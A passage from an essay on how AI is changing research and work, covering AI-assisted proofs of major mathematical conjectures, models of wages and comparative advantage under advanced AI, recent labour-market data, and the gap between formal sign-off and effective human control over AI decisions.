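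Evidence about today's AI is scarce even in chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mapped 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023. Only seven groups measured synergy between people and AI, and none of those used a language model. They also warn that a study can show augmentation without showing synergy.

The engine's tournament win in 2017 came twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, but that interval is a poor guide to other work, where machines may improve faster or have less to practise on. The pattern is more likely to carry over than the timing. It should apply best to work that a machine can check itself, such as a proof or a program with good tests. It applies less well when people must first decide what they want, because the goal in chess is fixed.

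## What do people still contribute to research done with AI?

Unlike chess players, who share a fixed goal, researchers have to choose a problem. They then have to find an approach, carry it out, check the result and understand it. In 2026 AI systems solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and there are fairly good accounts of who did which step. Of the four projects in the table, the first two produced new proofs. In the other two, AI agents translated a proof that people had already found into a form that a computer can check line by line.

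| Project | Choosing the problem | Finding the approach | Carrying it out | Checking | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | People | A mathematician and an AI | Mostly the AI | Computers, using a statement that people had vetted | Incomplete |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | People | An AI system, using earlier human ideas | The AI system | A computer, then experts | A few experts |
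| Fermat's Last Theorem, computer-checked version | People | People, in the original proof | AI agents | A computer | Specialists, from the original proof |
| Classification of finite simple groups, computer-checked version | People | People, in the original proof | AI agents | A computer | Specialists, from the original proof |

### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is wrong by not much more than the square root of x. In his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified "toy" problem, and he steered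 the search towards a matching situation in the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

Claude supplied ideas as well as labour. The proof builds on an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler problem related to the hypothesis. A polynomial of degree 60 has at most 60 roots, counting repeated roots each time they occur, as 2 does three times in (x − 2)³. If someone can build a polynomial of degree 60 in which every solution of an equation is a root five times over, the equation has at most 60/5 = 12 solutions, and more repetition at the same degree would lower that limit.

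Mathematicians usually detect repeated roots by differentiating, but differentiation has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated the repetition with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand links for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge picked out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

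The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that current AI could not have found the proof by itself, and argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that a brilliant mathematician drove the whole process. An earlier attempt gives him some support. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had produced a new result as a by-product. By November, however, Alpöge and Claude also had newer ideas to build on, including OpenAI's, so Alpöge's guidance was not the only thing that had changed. Nobody has published a comparison in which Claude started from the same ideas without him.

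### What proof checkers leave to people

Mathematicians accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone had read all of it. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Volunteers certified the proof a day later. By then, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

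Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks with Claude's help and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed. The checkers themselves are ordinary programs that follow fixed rules, so a plausible-sounding mistake would not get past them.

People still had to make sure the computer was checking the right statement. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The proof then takes one line, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. A proof checker would accept it, even though it doesn't prove the original claim. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

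This human job can be very small. Anthropic describes how Claude agents worked largely by themselves for eleven days to produce a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements and checked one another's. People don't need to read these statements if the computer has checked every step, because a badly chosen one may waste time but can't make the final theorem false.

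Agents can also check human work more thoroughly than referees do. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated the human proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

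Alessandro Masullo posted a 940-page manuscript that claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument turned out to depend on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

### A conjecture that people had prepared

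An AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in three days, but the problem was worth proving because of years of work by people. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009. They wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits while reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer. Earlier researchers had shown that if a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits.

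PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives a small example with four bits, each 0 or 1:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all 16 inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.04/2 = 0.02, and the same goes for x₂. An ordinary computer should therefore read x₄ first, which narrows the range of f from 0.1–0.9 to either 0.1–0.4 or 0.6–0.9.

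The conjecture says that every polynomial of this kind has such a useful bit, unless its value hardly varies. For a polynomial of degree d, the new proof guarantees a bit with influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can therefore predict the quantum computer's answer for most strings by reading one influential bit after another, without reading exponentially more bits than the quantum computer does. Aaronson and Ambainis posed the problem and showed why it mattered by proving that this consequence would follow.

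PSI's system ran a non-public Anthropic model and used ideas from several human mathematicians. Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know how much PSI's software added to the model. He had not yet understood the proof when he wrote, but he trusted it because Lean had verified it and other experts had understood it. Those experts had settled a special case in August and wrote an exposition of the full proof. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. If so, the AI saved time on this problem but did not go beyond what people could do.

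### Who asks the questions?

The four projects are weak evidence that choosing problems is the research step that AI is least likely to take over. People had asked the question first in all four, but a proof becomes famous within days only if people already care about the problem. If an AI posed an important new question in 2026, mathematicians might take years to recognise its importance. Claude's by-product in August also shows that an AI can produce a result that nobody requested.

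Sometimes the hard part of research is finding the idea that makes a new question possible. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives the example of Alan Turing, who noticed in 1936 that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. He could then ask what such a clerk could never compute. Having AI prove old conjectures doesn't test whether it can find ideas like this.

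Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that choosing problems is a human responsibility, however capable AI becomes. He accepts that AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but argues that it can't decide what matters to people. He also wants mathematicians to give less credit for proofs now that proofs are easier to produce.

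Braverman is right that people decide their own interests, but a program may still predict them. Language models have already judged management research pitches better than experts did. If AI became equally good at predicting which theorems mathematicians would value, it could draw up the shortlist and leave people only the final choice. Funders might not even ask mathematicians to make that choice. Hofer (2026), in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, worries that institutions will set the direction without mathematicians if officials believe that AI can do all the mathematics.

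### Choosing experiments in AI research

AI researchers have to answer most of their questions with experiments rather than proofs. Experiments use expensive computing power, so it matters which ones researchers choose. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at choosing experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. *TasteVal* compared Claude's work with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts.

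Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as those best attempts. If the best expert needed 230 hours of computing to reach a result, the model would need roughly 100. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, a model nine months older would have been about 0.3 times as efficient as the best experts (2.3/8), and another year of growth would make models about 37 times as efficient (2.3 × 16). The trend can't continue forever, because some questions need a minimum number of experiments, however well a researcher chooses them.

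The result matters for the intelligence explosion because better choices get more research out of scarce chips. But it covers only part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn set the tasks, so the model didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking. Because the coding agent was fixed, the test also provides little evidence about who is better at carrying out experiments. It compares the model only with experts, not with an expert using the model, so it can't test for synergy.

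### Is understanding the human part?

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She called the paper's central construction "some alien craziness". She found the paper impossible to read without AI, and asked OpenAI's Astra model to put together claims scattered across it.

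If four experts each needed four weeks to understand one result, the 372 results would take 5,952 person-weeks, or more than 110 years of work for one person. AI systems would keep producing new results in the meantime.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, thinks mathematicians should put more effort into explaining proofs. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. Tao expects AI to speed up the first two stages most, causing unexplained proofs to accumulate. His rule of thumb is that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Even if a computer has verified a proof, he would call it incomplete if no human can properly explain it.

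By that standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when the checkers accepted it. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had little mastery of one of the fields that the later part of the argument relies on, and said he intended to understand the proof and explain it to others.

People started on that work within days, but AI did much of it too. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version less than a fiftieth as long. Rubinstein wrote an unfinished 265-page guide with three AI systems, which reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that identifies the steps the reader still has to take on trust.

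AI can therefore also take over part of the work of writing explanations. Tao finds that current systems do this unevenly, often dwelling on trivial steps and hurrying past the interesting ones. He also worries that their explanations may become too polished, because readers often learn where to slow down from signs that a human author struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma. But if the aim is for people to understand mathematics, they will still have to read and understand even a perfect explanation themselves.

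Some institutions now test directly whether authors understand their papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's experimental rules limit each author to five submissions and make those submissions public under the authors' names. Each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

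The video applies something like Tao's rule, though an author could rehearse an AI-written script. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *How Will We Judge?* (2026), reports a similar proposal for hiring. A group of theory faculty want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Etingof and Gerovitch's *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) also recommends judging mathematicians more by talks, discussion and oral examinations. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says he held his views before then.

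Claims about what people will still contribute are mostly recommendations about what they should do. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, write that responsibility for understanding results and judging their value has to "remain human", which is different from predicting that it will. Forecasts in this field also go out of date quickly. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, recalls saying as late as January that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. By November he was describing disrupted work, anxious colleagues and young researchers who didn't know what to do, although he still expected mathematics to thrive.

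### Squeezed out or moving to other steps?

One reading of 2026 is that AI is displacing people from research. It took over much of theorem proving within a year, it is getting better at choosing experiments, and it already helps write explanations. Alpöge's guidance may have been essential in November but could become unnecessary with a later model, as human partners did in chess.

Human work may instead be moving to different steps. After Claude finished the Riemann proof, mathematicians checked it, shortened it, explained it and looked for what else its method could prove. In Aaronson's post, Moshkovitz imagined a mathematical world that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, which AI could help check and carry out.

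Researchers could tell these readings apart by removing people from one step at a time and seeing what gets worse. Counting how busy mathematicians are wouldn't work, because a famous proof would cause a burst of activity either way. Researchers could instead randomly assign half of 200 open problems to mathematicians working with an AI and the other half to the same AI alone, with the same computing budget. If the pairs solved 60 and the AI alone solved 40, human guidance would have added 20 solutions per hundred problems. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether that advantage was disappearing.

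In a project called First Proof, mathematicians contribute research questions whose answers they know but have never posted online. Tao reports that at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems in the second batch, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. The project could also test synergy if a group of other mathematicians tried the problems with the same systems.

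Similar experiments could cover the first and last steps of research. Researchers could mix questions posed by people with questions posed by AI, hide the source of each, and count how many of each kind led to further work after a few years. They could also give students explanations written by AI alone or by AI with a mathematician, then test them on a new problem. If human work is shifting to these steps, people should lose their advantage in finding proofs but keep it in posing questions and writing explanations. If AI is replacing people at every step, they should eventually lose their advantage in those tasks too.

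Even if people keep an advantage at those steps, they will need to learn the skills behind it. Braverman says mathematicians acquired their judgement through years of learning to do mathematics. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his difficult papers, and Alpöge had been preparing for the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. If students let AI do this work, fewer of them may learn to recognise a good question or a bad explanation. Tao therefore wants tight limits on AI in the training of young mathematicians. Experiments with today's mathematicians wouldn't reveal this problem, because these mathematicians trained before AI could do the work for them.

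## Would human work keep its value if machines did everything better?

Even if AI became better than mathematicians at every step of research, employers might still have a reason to pay mathematicians, based on the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. The theory explains why two countries gain from trade even when one makes everything more efficiently. People who expect human work to keep its value often rely on this theory, but it guarantees less than they hope.

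### Trading with a better worker

Suppose an AI system can design 100 proteins or prepare 20 tax returns in an hour, while a person can design one protein or prepare two returns.

| | Protein designs an hour | Tax returns an hour | Designs given up for each return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up five designs for every return it prepares, while the person gives up only half a design. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in tax returns. If the person and the AI's owner trade at four designs per return, both gain. The person can prepare two returns in an hour and swap them for eight designs, instead of making one design in that time. The owner gives up eight designs for the two returns instead of ten.

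The person's two returns save the AI six minutes, so an employer will pay at most the price of six minutes of the AI's time for the person's hour. While computing power is scarce, its price depends on what else it could be used for. If a design sells for $5, an hour of the AI's time can earn $500, so the person can earn up to $50 an hour. As companies build more data centres, the price of the AI's time falls towards the cost of building and running the machines.

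| Price of an hour of AI | Price of a design | Price of a return | Most the person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5 | $25 | $50 |
| $100 | $1 | $5 | $10 |
| $20 | $0.20 | $1 | $2 |

In every row an hour's pay buys ten designs, so the person still gains from trade. But food and rent may not get cheaper as fast as protein designs do. Someone who earns $2 an hour makes $16 in an eight-hour day, which isn't enough to live on if food and rent cost $40 a day.

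The theory doesn't guarantee a job either. An employer also has to pay for supervision, mistakes and the delay when a slow person holds up a fast project. If these cost more than $2 an hour, no wage is low enough to make hiring worthwhile. A legal minimum wage above $2 would have the same effect. As *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, the theory implies that some human labour will remain valuable, but it doesn't predict how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains.

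### Will computing power stay scarce?

The economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at "every conceivable task" (quoted in the IC² Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?*), but still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs. He argues that computing power will always have more valuable uses than doing most human jobs. In the example, the price of an AI's time therefore stays near the top row. When Smith reposted the article two years later, he complained that readers had mistaken a possibility for a certainty. He also accepts that the argument could fail if people had to outbid AI for land or electricity.

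The IC² Institute compares the AI with a busy executive who could write her own emails but has better uses for her time. The comparison leaves out that an AI, unlike the executive, can be copied, so a company can install another one whenever the work is worth more than the machine costs.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that pay could fall below what a person needs to stay alive. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Barnett defines AGI as technology that can replace people in all tasks, including physical ones and any new ones that appear later, so workers would have no other tasks to move to.

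Diminishing returns could then push wages down. In a standard model where labour receives two-thirds of income, the wage is proportional to

(other inputs / labour)^(1/3)

Here "labour" includes machines that do the same work as people, and "other inputs" means things such as land and buildings. If machines increase the supply of labour a thousandfold and the other inputs stay the same, the wage falls to a tenth of its old level. If the other inputs also grow a thousandfold, the wage doesn't change. A tenfold rise in productivity would also cancel the fall. Smith and Barnett can agree on the theory of trade and still disagree about wages because they expect different things to stay scarce.

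Low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also receive income from other sources, such as investments. Someone who lives only on wages would need to acquire shares or receive part of the gains through the government. The essay appears on the website of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs.

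### Complements and close substitutes

In many workplaces, people and AI do different parts of a job, rather than the same job as in the tax example. Econlib gives the example of radiologists, who may be worse than an algorithm at reading a chest X-ray but still talk to the patient, coordinate with other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. Cheaper readings could make radiologists more valuable.

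Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If human work becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to machine work, employers raise the ratio of machine to human work by σ per cent. Let H be the amount of human labour, M the amount of machine labour and Y total output. A common production function is

Y = (½H^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If each kind of labour earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, the human share of income is

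H^ρ/(H^ρ + M^ρ)

In this example, human and machine labour start out equal (H = M = 1), so people receive half of all income. Machine labour then grows a hundredfold while human labour stays the same.

| Elasticity (σ) | Total output | Human share of income | Human wages, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 2 | 99% | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 (close substitutes) | 30 | 9% | 5.5 times |
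| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 1% | No change |

When human labour and machines are strong complements, people receive almost all the income because their labour limits production. But output can at most double, however many machines companies add. When the two are close substitutes, the human share collapses even though wages rise more than fivefold. Pay can therefore rise while workers' share falls, although the owners of machines then gain much more than workers do.

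The example adds more of the same machines and includes no scarce land, so wages don't fall in any row. If the machines also learned to do people's part of the job, σ would rise. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single constant for how well human and AI labour complement each other, but according to its documentation the real pattern is probably more complex and changes over time. An elasticity measured among today's radiologists may therefore be of little use for predicting the next decade.

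### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model work as a set of small tasks ranked by complexity. In their model, machines take over the simple tasks first and then more complex ones, which pushes wages down by crowding people into the tasks that remain. Meanwhile, companies invest in more equipment, which pushes wages up because each person has more machinery to work with.

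Whether human work keeps its value depends largely on how many very complex tasks there are. Suppose the share of tasks above complexity x is 1/x, and machines start at complexity 1 and double the complexity they can handle every few years. After ten doublings, about one task in a thousand is left for people, and after twenty, about one in a million. Some human work always remains, and wages may rise forever if investment keeps up with automation. If instead the hardest task a person can do has a complexity of 1,000, machines pass it at the tenth doubling, when they reach 1,024. No tasks are then left that only people can do, and wages collapse. Because the brain is finite, a limit seems more likely than an endless supply of harder tasks that people can do.

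Wages can also fall before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than companies build up capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises four versions of the model. In the aggressive version, full automation arrives within five years, and labour soon becomes a perfect substitute for computing power. In another, wages eventually overtake the return on capital and start growing again. A few years of falling pay would therefore not prove that human work had permanently lost its value.

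### Would anyone miss us?

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) asks what happens once machines can do all work and computing power keeps growing. He calls some work "bottleneck" work. If the amount of it stayed fixed, the economy would stop growing or the price of that work would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy and food, advancing science and defending the country. "Supplementary" work can stay at a fixed level without holding up growth or becoming extremely expensive. He suggests that this includes arts and crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and possibly that of academic economists.

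Restrepo shows that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, even work that comparative advantage might lead people to specialise in. Suppose people produced all the energy and machines did everything else. As computing power grew and the number of people did not, energy would become ever scarcer, until it was worth using some of the machines to produce it too. People could keep producing energy, but alongside machines that do the same job.

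A person's work is then worth the computing power it saves. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + C)

Q is the available computing power, C is the computing power needed to replace every human worker, and A is the output from each unit. This is the row for perfect substitutes. Let A = 1 and C = 100.

| Computing power (Q) | Total output | Total wages | Human share |
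|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 99,900 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

Humans may keep doing all of the supplementary work, but it can't provide rising wages either, because employers would automate it if its pay rose above the cost of doing so.

Restrepo is less gloomy about the level of pay, and proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. He imagines a zone where people work without AGI, as they used to. If workers produced more there than the AGI economy paid them, moving them there would raise total output, and an efficient market would already have done so. The result concerns workers as a group, so some can still lose. For example, a translator with no other skills that machines lack takes a sudden cut when AI learns to translate, because her pay no longer includes a premium for scarce skill.

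The zone also needs land and energy. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if workers there must compete with the AGI economy for such resources, although he argues that wages and income from land combined would still rise. Wages alone could therefore fall, which would hurt workers who own no land. This is why Barnett can expect wages below subsistence without contradicting Restrepo's mathematics.

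The path to this long-run state depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages keep rising. If they have plenty of computing power but need better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay while raising pay for people with skills that machines still lack.

Restrepo also lets AI do science, and finds fast growth without a singularity. If computing power grows by 20 per cent a year, a typical version of his formula gives extraordinary but steady output growth of 30 per cent a year. However, he assumes the growth of computing power instead of deriving it. If companies spent a fixed share of output on new computers, better science would raise output, companies would buy more computers, and those would speed up science again. His equations would then produce the runaway growth of an intelligence explosion, unless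 something else became scarce.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes conditions under which human work survives. One is that computing power stops growing. Another is that some essential physical job remains impossible to automate, however much computing power is used. The second condition is hard to meet because it fails if a robot can do the job at all, even badly and expensively.

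*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disagrees with Restrepo's title and argues that people will be missed. It predicts that the cost of having people verify what machines do will be the real limit on growth, so people will move into setting goals, checking results and accepting liability. The prediction about checking is doubtful, because computers checked the Riemann proof and doctors often rejected correct AI diagnoses. Accepting liability is more likely to remain human work, since a law can require a person to do it, but it would be an odd basis for a career.

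### Can policy keep people valuable?

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers and companies put too much effort into machines that imitate people. A machine that can replace workers reduces their bargaining power and leaves them dependent on whoever controls the technology. Workers who do new things with a machine's help can still demand a share of what they produce. The trap is that people who lose their economic power may also lack the political power to change the arrangement.

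Brynjolfsson thinks companies have too much incentive to automate, partly because the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. He also argues that imitating human work limits progress. If someone had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery but no modern medicine. This is a good argument against copying existing jobs, but a weaker one against an AI that can invent new products by itself.

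In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) also think the market underinvests in tools that help workers. They blame poor incentives, the tendency to stick to a path already chosen, and an ideology that favours automation. They consider nine policy directions, including tax reform, stronger antitrust enforcement, investment in health care and education, and property rights in workers' expertise.

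A tool that makes workers more productive doesn't necessarily help them. If software lets an architect produce twice as many designs, architects gain work only if clients order more than twice as many. A tool that lets beginners do an expert's job helps the beginners but makes the expert's training less valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider technology clearly "pro-worker" only if it creates new tasks for people.

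The economist Joshua Gans objects that after reading the paper he still doesn't know what pro-worker AI is. He shares the aim of raising welfare and reducing inequality, but that aim doesn't tell an official which software to subsidise. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that a technology's effects on jobs result from millions of business decisions, which planners can't predict. Tax reform avoids part of this problem, because a government can stop favouring machines over workers without choosing particular products.

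Even a well-chosen policy may help workers only temporarily. New tasks protect workers only while people do them better or more cheaply than machines, and Barnett's AGI would learn those tasks too. Steering AI could still matter a great deal if it gave people decades of good wages or time to acquire shares in the machines.

### Work that people want people to do

Some customers care whether a person does the work. Chess fans still watch people play. A congregation may want a minister who shares its hopes and griefs, and may believe that only a person can lead its worship. A patient might accept a robot that lifts him out of bed but want a human nurse to sit with him.

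Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as it seems. He imagines an AI therapist with superhuman skill who never gets tired, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. For medical treatment, he is probably right that most people would choose the better result. But in sport or ministry, the human is part of what people want, so a faster or more eloquent machine is a different product.

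This kind of demand could support high wages. Suppose an economy with an income of 100 pays 60 in wages. AI then raises income to 1,000 and takes over everything except work that customers specifically want a person to do. If customers spend 6 per cent of their income on that work, and all of that money goes to the workers, total wages are still 60. At 10 per cent they rise to 100, and at 2 per cent they fall to 20. Workers' share of income falls from 60 per cent in all three cases, but they could be better or worse off.

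If the percentage stayed constant as income rose, the price of human work would rise without limit. Such work would be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, and machines could never do it, but he starts by assuming that no such bottleneck exists. The disagreement is therefore as much about future tastes as about technology, and people who grow up with AI companions may have different tastes from their grandparents.

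These jobs also differ in how many people they can employ. Millions of fans can watch the same few athletes, while a nurse can sit with only one patient at a time. Care could therefore provide far more jobs than sport, if patients or governments can pay. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He puts full employment ahead of cash payments because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions.

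### What has happened to jobs so far?

Irwin and Brown also describe a November 2026 report on American office work by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall is mostly due to employers hiring fewer people, rather than to workers losing their jobs.

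AI may be hurting beginners most. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. If companies stop hiring beginners, fewer people will gain the experience they need for senior work.

Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, according to the report. The timing supports this explanation. The decline began in April 2023, when few companies relied on AI, so AI can hardly have started it. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace. The pattern in entry-level job advertisements is better evidence of an effect from AI, because it comes from comparing industries that use AI a lot with the economy as a whole.

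In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market, with some impact on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. They did most of their analysis in June. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all, so these figures can't show what will happen when they use it heavily.

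So far, the AI boom may have created more jobs than it has destroyed. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what the American economy would look like without the boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about three-quarters of that went on imports, so it raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. When the estimate includes the rise in the stock market, which encourages people to spend, the boom raises GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

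These jobs exist because companies are building and investors feel rich. They don't show that people complement AI, and the gains could disappear if the boom ended. Furman left AI's effect on productivity out of the calculation, and calls the signs of such an effect "debatable and not large". In July he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that he expected annual growth in labour productivity to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent, not to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour doubles in 28 years at 2.5 per cent growth, and in just over seven years at 10 per cent.

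*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) quotes the economist Ilian Mihov, who said hospitals want more radiologists because AI lets each one get through far more scans. We would expect this if people and machines are complements and demand for scans rises greatly as their cost falls. The example shows that better machines can raise the demand for human work, but not that the demand will last once a machine can do the rest of the radiologist's job.

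AI could soon have a larger effect without a general collapse in wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published, includes an extreme case in which AI raises GDP by 32 per cent by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, wages are 11.5 per cent lower in cognitive occupations and grow faster in all others. In that scenario, office workers compete with machines, while people who do physical work benefit from the richer economy because machines can't yet replace them.

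## Would people still decide what happens?

People could lose their wages to machines and still be in charge. Someone without a job can vote, own shares or sit in parliament, and a government could consist entirely of people while machines did all the work. But formal authority is of little use to people without effective control, which is the ability to understand and change an outcome.

### Four hundred signatures a day

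Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend whether to accept each claim, and the law requires an official to sign every decision. The system makes 400 recommendations a day. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can check 24 claims in an eight-hour day and has to sign the other 376 without reading them. If 2 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, the system makes eight mistakes a day, and she will find about one every two days if she chooses which claims to check at random.

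The official has complete formal authority, because no decision takes effect without her signature, but she has effective control over only about 6 per cent of the claims. Her employer couldn't tell this from her approval rate, because someone who approves 99 per cent of recommendations may be checking a good system carefully or may not be reading them at all. Her employer could find out by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many she catches.

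A person can also understand a decision but have no power to change it. Fischer's *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans* gives the example of automatic line-calling in tennis. The system's decision is final, so a referee who thinks a call is wrong cannot overrule it.

People can keep effective control without checking every step. A homeowner who knows nothing about wiring still controls the job if she can see whether the lights work and can hire another electrician. People could likewise leave most decisions to machines and stay in control, as long as they could recognise bad results and replace the machines that produced them. Much of the disagreement about the long-run future is over whether people would keep those two abilities.

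### Why institutions might stop serving people

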